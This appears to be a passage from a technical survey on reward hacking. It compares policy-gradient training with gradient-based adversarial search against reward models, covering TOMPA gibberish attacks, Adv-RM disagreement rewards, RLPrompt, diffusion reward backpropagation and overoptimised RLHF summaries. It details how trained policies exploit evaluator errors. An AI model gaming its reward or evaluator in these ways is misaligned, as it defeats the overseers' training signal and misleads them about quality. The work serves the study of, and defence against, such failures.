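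A gradient attack doesn't depend on how often the policy writes a string, so it can find errors whose exposure is practically zero. Exposure is less useful for predicting later stages of training, because a pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake the pattern that dominated at first.

Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. When few real solutions earn a reward, an accepted exploit's reward is well above the average for its GRPO group. The exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. AIME problems are extremely hard for a 1.5B policy, so Tiwari and colleagues tested conditions that favoured reward hacking. A policy that could solve the problems might also have improved at mathematics, or exploited the errors more slowly.

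Lyu and colleagues studied only one small policy and patterns they already knew about. They did not run an input-gradient search, so their experiment explains why a policy misses some errors but doesn't compare the two methods directly.

### A fairer comparison

None of these experiments changes only the search method. A better test would run both searches on the same evaluator and the same set of flawed solutions, under two conditions. In the first, each search could edit the text only by inserting at most 100 tokens at a fixed position. In the second, each could replace the whole response with text up to a set length.

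GRPO can work under the first condition if the policy writes only the added tokens and the flawed solution stays fixed. GCG can work under the second if it starts from a response the policy wrote and can insert, delete and swap tokens. A third search, like RAL, should make the same kinds of edits as GCG without using the gradient, to show how much the gradient contributes.

All the searches should get the same computation, counting backward passes, response generation and policy updates. The researchers would also need several random seeds, many more than eight solutions, and a separate check of whether high-scoring responses are correct. If both methods fool the Qwen model when allowed to replace the solution, but neither does when required to keep it, the restriction on editing explains the conflicting results. If GCG finds high-scoring additions where Gumbel-softmax failed, the original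 attack was too weak.

If GCG finds an error that GRPO misses even when both can edit the same text, the next step would be to fine-tune the policy to trigger that error in about 1% of its responses, then run GRPO again without a KL penalty. If the policy then learns to exploit the error, the low starting probability of triggering it was probably the obstacle. Repeating the run with different values of the KL coefficient β would show how large a penalty is needed to prevent the policy from learning the exploit.

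## Reinforcement learning aimed deliberately at adversarial inputs

Policies trained with RLHF usually exploit a reward model in readable language. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to search for adversarial inputs deliberately. They still train a policy on the scores of its own samples, but they change the text the evaluator reads, the reward, or the kind of text the policy must write. Some of these policies write complete gibberish, and comparing the setups helps explain what normally keeps a policy fluent.

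### Scrambling the policy's words

In ordinary RLHF, a program turns the policy's tokens into text and then splits the text into the reward model's own tokens, so the reward model receives the same text that the policy generated. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, the Token Mapping Perturbation Attack (TOMPA), replaces this step with a fixed map that converts each of the policy's tokens into another token for the reward model. One such map is a random permutation of the vocabulary. It might turn every "the" into "Concat", every "dog" into "login" and every "ran" into "seven", so when the policy generates "the dog ran", the reward model receives "Concat login seven".

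A permutation doesn't add or remove any possible strings. The policy could still get "the dog ran" to the reward model by writing whichever three tokens the map turns into those words. The map only changes how probable each string is. If Φ⁻¹ reverses the map, the reward model reads string z with probability

π( Φ⁻¹(z) | x ).

Suppose the policy gives a 100-token story a log-probability of −1 nat per token, but would give the scrambled version −10 nats per token. The map raises the log-probability of the scrambled version reaching the reward model from −1,000 nats to −100 nats, the same as the readable story had without the map. TOMPA with a permutation is therefore ordinary policy-gradient training from a very unusual starting distribution.

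Zhang and colleagues trained with GRPO on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They went through the prompts ten times with eight responses per prompt, for a total of 800,000 responses of up to 2,048 tokens each. They set the KL penalty to zero, but the penalty could not have kept the text readable anyway. It compares the policy with the reference policy before the map, so it would have held the policy close to scrambled prose.

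Against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the average reward under a random permutation rose from −18.15 to +43.78. *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* (2026), another version of the same paper, describes runs with an identity map, which passes on each token ID unchanged. The identity map also scrambles the text when the policy and the reward model come from different families, because the same ID, such as 5,000, stands for different tokens in the Llama and Qwen vocabularies.

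| Reward model | Map | Trained policy | GPT-5's answers | Random tokens | Responses that beat GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Random permutation | +43.78 | +17.48 | −3.42 | 100% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | Identity | +33.64 | +17.48 | −3.42 | 98.0% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | Random permutation | +14.81 | +8.12 | −7.94 | 92.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | Identity | +16.86 | +8.12 | −7.94 | 97.9% |

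The identity result on the Llama model might only reflect how the reward model scores untrained tokens. The Qwen policy's vocabulary is larger than the reward model's, so every token number above the reward model's range became its last token. The resulting responses consisted largely of reserved tokens, unused placeholders that ordinary text never contains. However, the permutation run scored even higher on the same reward model, with strings that included ordinary vocabulary such as "Concat".

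### Why scores alone were enough

At the start of training, the scrambled responses scored even worse than random tokens. But GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so it can start learning as long as some scrambled responses score higher than others.

In groups of eight random strings, the lowest reward averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33 on the Llama model, a spread of about 1.8 points. On the Qwen model the spread was about 2.2 points. The spread may have been different for the starting policy's scrambled prose, which wasn't uniformly random, but there must have been some, or the average reward could not have risen.

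Sampling more random strings would not have been enough. If their scores follow a bell curve, a spread of 1.8 points in groups of eight implies a standard deviation of about 0.64. That would put GPT-5's average more than 30 standard deviations above the average for random tokens. The policy reached that level by repeatedly shifting its distribution a little and sampling from the new one, hundreds of times. In the identity run against the Llama model, the average reward rose slowly for the first 500 steps and then much faster.

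Repetition probably made it easier for the policy to raise its score. If each occurrence of a token raises the score slightly, the policy can learn to write that token more often without finding a precise arrangement of 2,000 tokens. This fits the finished responses, which repeat a few fragments over and over.

One of the paper's tests seems at first to contradict this. Zhang and colleagues truncated the finished responses from the identity runs at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. Responses cut to fewer than 1,024 tokens had low or negative scores. On the Llama model, a response cut at 1,792 tokens scored about +7, while the full 2,048 tokens scored more than +30. The last eighth of the response therefore added more than 20 points, so the score appears to rise abruptly rather than gradually.

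The policy, however, never had to get past that sharp rise in score. During training it was scored only on complete responses, and it could improve a long response by changing the tokens in it. The cut responses differ from one another only in length, because their tokens are already in final form.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model has errors that appear only at sufficient length. That may be right, but a reward model normally computes its score at the last token, and cutting a response short also changes which token that is. Deleting 256 tokens from the middle but keeping the ending would help separate the two explanations. If length is the cause, a GCG run on a string of 20 or even 133 tokens could miss the error completely, however good its gradients are.

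### Rewarding disagreement between two reward models

TOMPA changes where the policy starts. Bukharin and colleagues left the starting point alone, beginning with the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and changed the reward. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models. R₁ is the target of the attack and R₂ is a second opinion, with both sets of scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The policy receives

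R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x),

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise.

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting policy's responses to that prompt. The constant C is there to make any response below the threshold worth less than any response above it. (The paper gives C as −25, which would do the opposite, so the sign is presumably a slip.) The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, T = 0 and C = 25, three imaginary responses would receive these rewards:

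| Response | Target R₁ | Second model R₂ | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer that both models like | 2 | 2 | −18 |
| An odd answer that only the target accepts | 0.5 | −3 | +30.5 |
| Nonsense that both models reject | −3 | −3 | −28 |

The policy learns to avoid the good answer even though the target scores it highest. Once a response passes the threshold, lowering the second model's score by one point earns as much reward as raising the target's score by ten. Adv-RM therefore looks for text that the target scores slightly above average and the second model scores very low. Ordinary RLHF on the target would give the policy no incentive to prefer such text.

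The researchers first tested this in a synthetic setting where a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, stood in for human judges. R₁ and R₂ were smaller reward models trained on its labels and differed only in the order of their training data. For comparison, the researchers again over-trained an ordinary policy on the target's score, this time for 150 steps instead of the best-performing 50. The strict test in the table, described earlier, counts only responses that the gold model rates far below average.

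| Method | Training prompts | Training prompts, strict test | New prompts | New prompts, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 99.31% | 92.91% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary over-optimisation | 8.31% | 2.85% | 7.59% | 1.34% |
| TextFooler (synonym swaps) | 9.57% | 0% | 18.8% | 0% |

The first two rows have the same starting policy and target, so the change in the reward probably explains most of the gap. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because the researchers generated four Adv-RM responses per prompt and kept the one on which the reward models disagreed most. The Adv-RM reward also lacks the KL term found in the usual RLHF objective.

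In further tests, success depended heavily on the details of the reward. With equal weights on the two reward models, success on the strict test fell from 92.91% to 16.41%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the policy could then earn a high reward by writing text that both models disliked.

Adv-RM also worked on large public reward models. Human judges confirmed the attack on all the sampled pairs for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% of those for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B and 79% of those for Nemotron-4-340B. For the over-trained policies described earlier, the confirmation rate was only 18–24%. When the language model Llama 405B was the judge, it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70B model, so it may have misjudged many of the same responses as the reward model.

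Each reward model had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model rewarded nonsense in the middle of a long answer, and the 340B model rewarded missing punctuation. Zhang and colleagues classify these attacks as human-readable, but an answer that turns into nonsense halfway through isn't fully readable. An ordinary chat model had learned to write partial gibberish without having its vocabulary scrambled.

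A search based on disagreement can't find errors that both reward models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. That excludes many fluent exploits. If both models overrate long answers or jargon, a long or jargon-filled answer also raises R₂, and the policy loses about ten times as much reward as it gains. Adv-RM therefore steers the policy away from the most common biases and towards one model's peculiarities, which is partly why the outputs it finds are strange.

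### Whether aimed attacks find errors that matter in ordinary training

Adv-RM appears to find some errors that ordinary policies also reach, because fixing the errors it finds improves ordinary training. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the adversarial responses to a reward model's training data, labeling each as worse than a normal response, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, ordinary RLHF could run for about three times as many steps before reward hacking began.

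Policies' best results during training improved only slightly. The main benefit was that results stayed good for longer, as one would expect if the retraining removed errors that policies normally reach late in a run.

The search in Adv-RM seems to add something beyond showing the reward model more bad text. The researchers compared Adv-RM with RRM, a method that adds responses to unrelated prompts as the losing examples, without searching for them. RRM was a strong competitor, but training with Adv-RM was still much more stable. Two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, against 224 for ordinary RLHF. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar to one another.

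### Gibberish in very short prompts

Reinforcement learning produced gibberish several years before TOMPA, in a task unrelated to reward models. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to write prompts of a few tokens that would make another language model classify text or rewrite it in a different style. The policy was a small trainable network inside a frozen language model, distilGPT-2. It was rewarded according to how well the other model then did the task, and had no access to that model's gradients.

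Many of the best prompts made no sense. One prompt for changing the sentiment of a restaurant review was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". The prompt "imentariesariesaryary" reached 80% accuracy on news classification. The style-transfer prompts had an average perplexity of 254,000 under GPT-2, though this varied widely between prompts. Uniform guessing over GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 50,000, so these prompts were as improbable as many GCG strings.

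Deng and colleagues then restricted each token to the 20 most likely under GPT-2. This lowered perplexity to 82.1 and produced readable prompts such as "I love my life (". The prompts also became less effective, with a combined score for preserving meaning, changing style and writing grammatically falling from about 61 to 47.

A longer instruction that a person wrote in plain English scored 62.3, so gibberish does not inherently make a better prompt than fluent text. The policy was limited to five tokens, too few to write that instruction.

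The length limit may also explain how the policy reached gibberish. For classification, it sampled each token from its 256 most likely choices, so 65,536 two-token prompts were possible at any one time. Training drew 96,000 samples, which exceeds that number. A chat policy that writes hundreds of tokens per answer cannot sample anywhere near that share of its possible answers, and each unlikely token it tries makes the whole answer less probable.

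*RLPrompt* is weaker evidence about reward models than TOMPA or Adv-RM, because its gibberish prompts improved performance on the task and so deserved most of their reward. The researchers expected evaluator errors, such as a prompt that makes the model answer "positive" to everything, and designed the reward to discourage them. *RLPrompt* also used a version of soft Q-learning, which learns to estimate the value of each possible next token, instead of a standard policy gradient, but it still learned only from the scores of its own samples.

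Of the three studies, only this one included a search that uses input gradients. That search, Shin and colleagues' AutoPrompt method, averaged 56.7% accuracy on seven classification datasets, while five-token prompts found by reinforcement learning averaged 75.8%. A search without input gradients can therefore do better than one with them, but AutoPrompt is a poor proxy for GCG, which beat it by a wide margin in Zou and colleagues' tests.

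In the later paper *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, the policy writes only an instruction for a second language model, and the evaluator reads that model's answers. TOMPA's evaluator also reads something other than the policy's own text, but the effect here is the opposite, because the answers come from a model that normally writes fluent text, however odd the instruction becomes. The trained policy also raised scores when the researchers replaced both the judge and the answering model with ones it had never trained on. Adv-RM's attacks, by contrast, did not transfer at all between the two Nemotron reward models. An exploit that works through good-looking answers may be more likely to fool several evaluators than one that depends on a single model's quirks.

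### What keeps an ordinary policy fluent

TOMPA shows that policy gradients can find gibberish when the starting distribution favours it. Adv-RM adds that a policy with a normal starting distribution can also shift partly towards nonsense if the objective rewards it. Fluency therefore seems to depend largely on the policy's starting distribution and what the objective rewards.

Policies tend to stay fairly close to their starting model even without a KL penalty to keep them there. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward that recorded only success or failure. At similar accuracy, these policies had moved much less from the original model, measured in KL divergence, than models trained on fixed example answers. A simpler on-policy method that did not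 lower the probability of wrong answers also produced small shifts, so the researchers attribute the effect to learning from the policy's own samples.

Suppose 10% of a model's responses to a problem are correct. The closest policy that is always correct keeps those responses in their old proportions and drops the rest, at a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the original model. A policy that always writes one particular correct response, which the original model wrote once in a million samples, is 13.8 nats away. Both earn the full reward. In a simplified setting, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest policy that earns the full reward.

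The argument depends on gibberish and ordinary correct answers earning the same reward, as they do when a checker gives 1 for any accepted answer. The Skywork reward model scores the gibberish 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. If an ordinary policy found a gradual route to such text, continued training without a penalty would keep pushing it towards the gibberish. Starting with a fluent policy makes gibberish hard to reach, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay fluent. Kwa and colleagues' PPO run went from reasonable prose to "the the the" even with a penalty, once the reward for that word was large enough.

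Normal training doesn't use a scrambling map. A run that removed the map but kept everything else in TOMPA the same, including the lack of a KL penalty, would better test whether the starting distribution explains the gibberish. If that policy wrote flattering prose after 800,000 samples, the map would be the likely cause of the gibberish. If it also produced nonsense, the lack of a penalty would matter more than the starting distribution.

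Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Bukharin and colleagues ran GCG on their reward models, so their results show that reinforcement learning can reach some gibberish, but not that it reaches the same gibberish as an input-gradient attack. The older gradient attack on Starling doesn't provide the missing comparison, because it used a narrow search on a different reward model. A more direct test would start GCG from one of TOMPA's finished responses. If a few token swaps raised the score well above +44, GRPO would have missed errors very close to the text its policy had already learned to produce.

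## Training that passes the evaluator's gradient to the policy

GCG uses the evaluator's derivatives to edit text directly. Some training methods instead train a policy, as RLHF does, but use the evaluator's input gradient to update the policy's weights. Comparing these methods with policy-gradient training shows what the input gradient adds when a policy still has to produce the output. Most of the evidence comes from image generators, because these methods need an output that can change smoothly.

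### From the score to the policy's weights

Write the policy's output as y = f_θ(x, ε), where x is the prompt, θ the weights and ε some random noise. If the noise stays fixed, a small change in the weights changes the output slightly, which changes the score slightly. The chain rule multiplies the two effects:

∂r/∂θ = Jᵀ · g, where g = ∂r/∂y and J = ∂y/∂θ.

Here g is the input gradient, which an attacker would also use. J describes how each part of the output changes with each weight.

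Suppose an image has two pixels and the policy has one weight, which brightens both pixels equally. If the evaluator's gradient g is (3, −1), the score rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker. Someone editing the image can make both changes, but the policy can only move both pixels in the same direction. The score's derivative with respect to the weight is 3 − 1 = 2, so training brightens both pixels, including the one that should get darker. If g is (1, −1), the derivative is zero and training stops, although a direct edit would still raise the score.

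In general, a direct edit with step size η changes the output by η · g, while a training step changes it by about η · J · Jᵀ · g. The factor J · Jᵀ shrinks or removes any change that the weights can't easily make. A real generator has hundreds of millions of weights, so this rules out much less than in the example. But the same weights produce the images for every prompt and every draw of noise, so a pixel pattern that helps only one image has little influence on the update.

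The gradient still provides far more information than a score. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, and the gradient estimates the effect of changing each one. The policy can therefore learn how to raise the score without first sampling a better image. However, the gradient describes the score only near images that the policy already produces. Neither kind of training finds an error that is far from all of these images and has no slope leading to it.

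For a language model, sampling a token blocks the evaluator's gradient from reaching the policy. Suppose the policy gives "good" a probability of 0.60 and "bad" 0.40, and the program writes "good" if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.60. If the number is 0.3, raising the probability of "good" to 0.61 changes nothing. If it is 0.605, the same increase changes the word from "bad" to "good" and the score jumps. So for a fixed random number, the derivative of the score with respect to the probability is zero almost everywhere. The average score over many draws changes smoothly with the probabilities, which is why the score-function estimator works on text.

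### Training an image generator both ways

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, often 50. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced DDPO, a policy-gradient method for these models. Each step adds a little fresh noise of a known distribution, so DDPO can calculate the probability of the step the model took. It makes all the steps behind an above-average image more likely, and it needs only the image's score.

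*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which instead passes the reward's derivative back through the denoising steps. AlignProp, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), does the same but randomly varies how many steps the derivative passes through. ReFL, an earlier method introduced with the reward model *ImageReward* (2023), stops at a random late step, predicts the finished image in a single step and differentiates only through that prediction.

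Training on the same reward is much faster with the gradient. Clark and colleagues maximised the score of the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10, more than 200 times faster than DDPO. Prabhudesai and colleagues compared AlignProp with DDPO on this predictor and on Human Preference Score v2 (HPSv2), a reward model trained on people's choices between images. AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same hardware. The table gives average scores after 100 passes through the training prompts.

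| Evaluator and prompts | Untrained model | DDPO | AlignProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor, training animals | 5.73 | 7.18 | 8.94 |
| Aesthetic predictor, new animals | 5.64 | 6.82 | 8.71 |
| HPSv2, training prompts | 2.74 | 2.87 | 3.30 |
| HPSv2, new prompts | 2.86 | 2.93 | 3.32 |

The higher HPSv2 scores partly reflect better images. Human judges preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's for quality 82.4% of the time and for how well they matched the prompt 63.6% of the time.

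A more complete gradient isn't always more useful. On HPSv2, which Clark and colleagues report on a different scale, the untrained model scored 0.270. Differentiating through all 50 steps raised this to 0.303, but differentiating through only the last step raised it to 0.347. They found that the gradient grew out of control over long chains of steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues found the opposite ranking for their method, with an average of 2.91 for the last step alone and 3.30 for a random number of steps. The two teams used different versions of the generator and different training settings, and their results don't show why the rankings differ.

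Scores alone can also yield a rough input gradient. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) generates two images from the same starting noise, with small random differences between them. If the images differ by Δx and their scores by ΔR, training pushes the generator in the direction ΔR · Δx, towards the higher-scoring image. For small differences, ΔR is about g · Δx, where g is the evaluator's input gradient. If Δx pointed in every direction equally often, the average of ΔR · Δx would be proportional to g. In practice the differences come from the generator, so the estimate covers only the ways its images vary.

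Black-box access is therefore less limiting for images than for text. The method reached higher rewards than Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators, in less time and with fewer artefacts.

### What the exploits look like

One might expect policy-gradient training to find readable tricks and reward gradients to find strange textures, and the clearest readable trick does come from a policy-gradient method, DDPO. Black and colleagues asked for a given number of animals and had LLaVA, a model that describes images in words, judge the results. The policy learned to write something like the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

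DRaFT and AlignProp weren't tested on the LLaVA evaluator, and neither could have used it directly, because gradients can't pass through the written description LLaVA produces. The trick may therefore be due more to the evaluator than to the search method.

DDPO and DRaFT had similar results on the most similar evaluators they faced. Black and colleagues rewarded DDPO's images for having a large file size after JPEG compression, and Clark and colleagues rewarded DRaFT's for losing a lot of detail in compression. DDPO's images eventually turned into noise with no recognisable content. DRaFT's developed strong fine-grained texture and also lost their meaning, and along the way an octopus grew more than eight arms. Noise is hard to compress, so these scores were accurate, but they measured image quality poorly.

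| Reward | Policy gradient (Black and colleagues) | Reward gradient (Clark and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | Photographs became artistic drawings | Better images at first, then nearly identical ones |
| Hard to compress | Noise without recognisable content | Fine-grained texture and loss of meaning |
| Number of animals, as described by LLaVA | A misspelled number written in the picture | Not tested |

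Later work mixes the categories further. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) found that policy gradients produced recognisable additions late in training, such as people the prompt hadn't mentioned, and a drift towards animation. But *GRPO-Guard* (2025) shows DanceGRPO, another policy-gradient method, covering images with horizontal and vertical stripes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found unrealistic artefacts with high scores under every type of reward it examined.

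Reward gradients also produce ordinary-looking biases. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports more reward hacking when training covers only the late denoising steps. It suggests that PickScore, another model of human preferences, favors smooth images and that the generator was overfitting to this preference. Late steps mostly set fine detail, so the choice of which steps receive the gradient may affect what kind of evaluator error the training exploits.

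Both approaches can also collapse to one image. When Prabhudesai and colleagues always differentiated through every step, the model generated the same image for every prompt within two passes through the data. *TMPO* (2026) describes GRPO collapsing onto a single type of high-scoring image even with a KL penalty. An evaluator that scores images one at a time can't penalise a lack of variety. If one image scores 9.0 and another 8.9, always producing the first gives the highest average. Clark and colleagues disabled a random 95% of the aesthetic predictor's connections during training, and the images still collapsed.

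Some artefacts may have little to do with evaluator errors. McAllister and colleagues argue that most of a Flow-GRPO update is noise that doesn't affect the reward. Over a long run, these random changes accumulate and can damage the image without changing its score. An exploit should raise the score, so one could test for this by removing the artefact and checking whether the score falls.

Reward gradients seem to share something with adversarial attacks. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) traces reward hacking in this kind of training to places where small changes in the image change the score sharply. To reduce it, the paper takes gradients from a flattened version of the reward, obtained by perturbing both inputs and parameters, without retraining the reward model. The evaluation relied mainly on other automatic scores, with a limited human study.

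An experiment by Clark and colleagues comes closest to showing what difference the policy makes. They trained the generator on prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when ResNet-50, an image classifier, labelled the result as a cat. Someone who edits pixels directly can usually fool such a classifier with changes too faint to see. The trained generator instead drew animals that kept most of their original shape but had cat-like textures. So even with the evaluator's gradient, training finds only errors that the policy's weights can produce, which for this generator meant visibly changing the animal. This limit doesn't guarantee a sensible image, since the same generator could also learn to produce meaningless texture.

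None of these studies compared the exploits at equal scores. Reward-gradient training usually reaches a higher score in the same time, so its images may look worse partly because it has optimised the score further.

### Value functions that overrate untried actions

Robot control offers a second comparison. The policy outputs a continuous action, such as the force on a joint, and a critic Q(s, a) predicts the total reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. Deterministic policy gradient trains the policy μ_θ in the direction

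∇_a Q(s, a) · ∇_θ μ_θ(s), at a = μ_θ(s).

The first factor is an input gradient, where the critic is the evaluator and the action is its input. The name is slightly confusing because an ordinary policy gradient has no such factor.

In offline learning, the robot has only a fixed set of records and can't try new actions. Suppose every recorded action a lies between 0 and 1. The true return is a up to a = 1 and 2 − a beyond that. A critic that fits a straight line to the records learns Q = a, which is correct for every recorded action. Its slope is 1 everywhere, so training keeps increasing the policy's action past 1. At a = 5, the critic predicts a return of 5, but the true return is −3.

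A robot that could act would soon discover the mistake. It would try a = 2, get a return of 0 instead of the predicted 2, and correct the critic. With fixed records, no correction arrives, and the error can spread. Critics usually learn from a target that includes their own prediction for the next situation:

target = reward + γ · Q( s′, μ_θ(s′) ).

With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 8 in the next situation raises the target for the current action by 7.92, so the critic also overrates actions that are in the records.

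In 2019, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem extrapolation error. Their remedy, which resembles the KL penalty in RLHF, restricts the policy to actions close to those that a model of the recorded data would generate. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, instead adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the predictions for actions the critic rates highly and raises them for recorded actions. This resembles Bukharin and colleagues' retraining of reward models on adversarial responses, except that conservative Q-learning lowers predictions without checking whether the actions are bad.

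This failure, too, can occur without the derivative. An offline learner with a short list of actions can score each one and choose the highest, and it will also favour actions that the critic overrates because they are missing from the data. The derivative extends this search to a continuous range of actions. A frozen reward model in RLHF has the same weakness as the offline critic, because nobody corrects its scores as the policy moves to unfamiliar text.

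Clark and colleagues also tried deterministic policy gradient on image generation. They adapted the reward model to predict the final score from partly denoised images and used it as the critic. This method learned faster than differentiating through all 50 steps but slower than the best versions of DRaFT. The critic's predictions were poor for the noisiest images.

### Soft tokens and straight-through estimates

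Soft tokens and straight-through estimators are two common ways to restore the derivative for a language model. A soft token is a blend of token embeddings like the one in Tiwari and colleagues' attack, but weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it changes smoothly with them. A straight-through estimator gives the evaluator a real token but calculates the derivative as if it had given a soft one.

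*UniRL* (2025) uses the straight-through version in a model that both generates and interprets images. The model generates each image as a series of discrete tokens, so the same problem arises as with text. Gumbel-softmax gives token i a soft weight of

exp( (log π_i + G_i) / τ ) / Σ_j exp( (log π_j + G_j) / τ ),

where G_i is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and τ is a temperature. At a low temperature, almost all the weight falls on one token. The interpreting part can then pass its gradient back to the generating part.

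Recent work on soft tokens in language models mostly doesn't use the evaluator's gradient. In *SofT-GRPO* (2025), the model reasons in soft tokens, but the reward enters as an ordinary GRPO advantage, so training makes the random noise behind above-average answers more likely. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) adds noise to the soft tokens so that reinforcement learning has different attempts to compare. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to backpropagate a preference reward model's gradient into a language model's text and report which errors this finds.

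The mathematics gives some idea of what to expect. Let p_v be the policy's probability for token v at one position, E_v the token's embedding and Ē the average embedding under those probabilities. Leaving out the Gumbel noise and setting the temperature to one, the derivative of the score with respect to the token's logit is

p_v · (E_v − Ē) · g.

The factor after p_v is almost the same estimate that GCG uses to shortlist swaps, except that it compares the new token with the policy's average token instead of the current one. But here the estimate is multiplied by p_v, the policy's probability for the new token. A token with a probability of 0.1 and an estimated gain of 0.5 gets a push of 0.05. A token with a probability of one in a million and an estimated gain of 10 gets a push of only 0.00001, although GCG would shortlist it first.

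This makes rare tokens hard to reach, but probably not as hard as in ordinary RLHF. RLHF can't reinforce a particular string of 100 tokens at −10 nats each, because the policy will never sample it. The formula gives each token a gradient at its own position, even if the policy hasn't sampled any of them, and a token's low probability reduces that gradient but doesn't eliminate it. This training might therefore reach gibberish that RLHF misses, even from the same starting distribution.

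It would also inherit the errors of the estimate. GCG scores its candidates before accepting one, whereas a straight-through update changes the weights without checking whether the suggested tokens raise the score. Soft tokens avoid part of this problem because the reward model scores the same blend that the policy passes to it, but a blend may not correspond to any text. The score could then rise throughout training while the policy's responses in real tokens get no better, even by the reward model's scoring.

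## What ordinary training runs have found

Researchers run ordinary training to get a better policy, and they find evaluator errors as a side effect. These runs show which errors policy gradients reach when nobody is looking for them, but the literature includes only the errors that someone noticed.

### Summaries that people stopped preferring

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early and detailed account, describes training language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Labellers compared pairs of summaries, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the policy on its scores with a KL penalty. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on example summaries.

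To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, the researchers then trained policies against an earlier version of it, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

The paper prints samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 from its starting model. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" and continued with complaints about his fitness progress, swearing and more misspellings. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used many of the same phrases in nearly the same order. A reader can still tell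 roughly what each post was about, so this text falls between a fluent exploit and gibberish.

The KL divergence also indicates how improbable this style was at the start, because it covers all of the policy's summaries, not just one string. If most of the policy's summaries of a post have a log-probability ratio close to the average of 250 nats, those summaries together had a probability of about e^(−250), or one in 10^108, under the starting model, so no training run could have sampled one of them at the start.

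The policy must therefore have reached this style in stages. Each casual word or stock complaint may have raised the score a little by itself. The starting model had learned from Reddit summaries, so it probably wrote "pls" and "dude" sometimes, and training could have made such words more common before combining them.

A stronger penalty kept other policies closer to the starting model, where the same reward model still gave useful scores. In this case, the penalty largely determined whether a policy reached the bad summaries.

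The more successful policies may have exploited a milder error. They learned to write longer summaries, and the final reward models were biased towards length. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Any policy's early samples commonly vary in length, so policy-gradient search could easily find this bias. But length explains only part of the improvement. After the researchers controlled for it, labellers still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

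### How far quality rises before it falls

Gao and colleagues measured this decline with their gold reward model. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices, then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the change in gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

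reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d).

Here α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) Both constants are fitted separately for each method.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at a distance of α/(2β) for best-of-n and e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. Since KL divergence is the square of d, these points are at 4 and about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, respectively.

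KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more of it to produce the same improvement and the same damage. A policy can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the score. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the two looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

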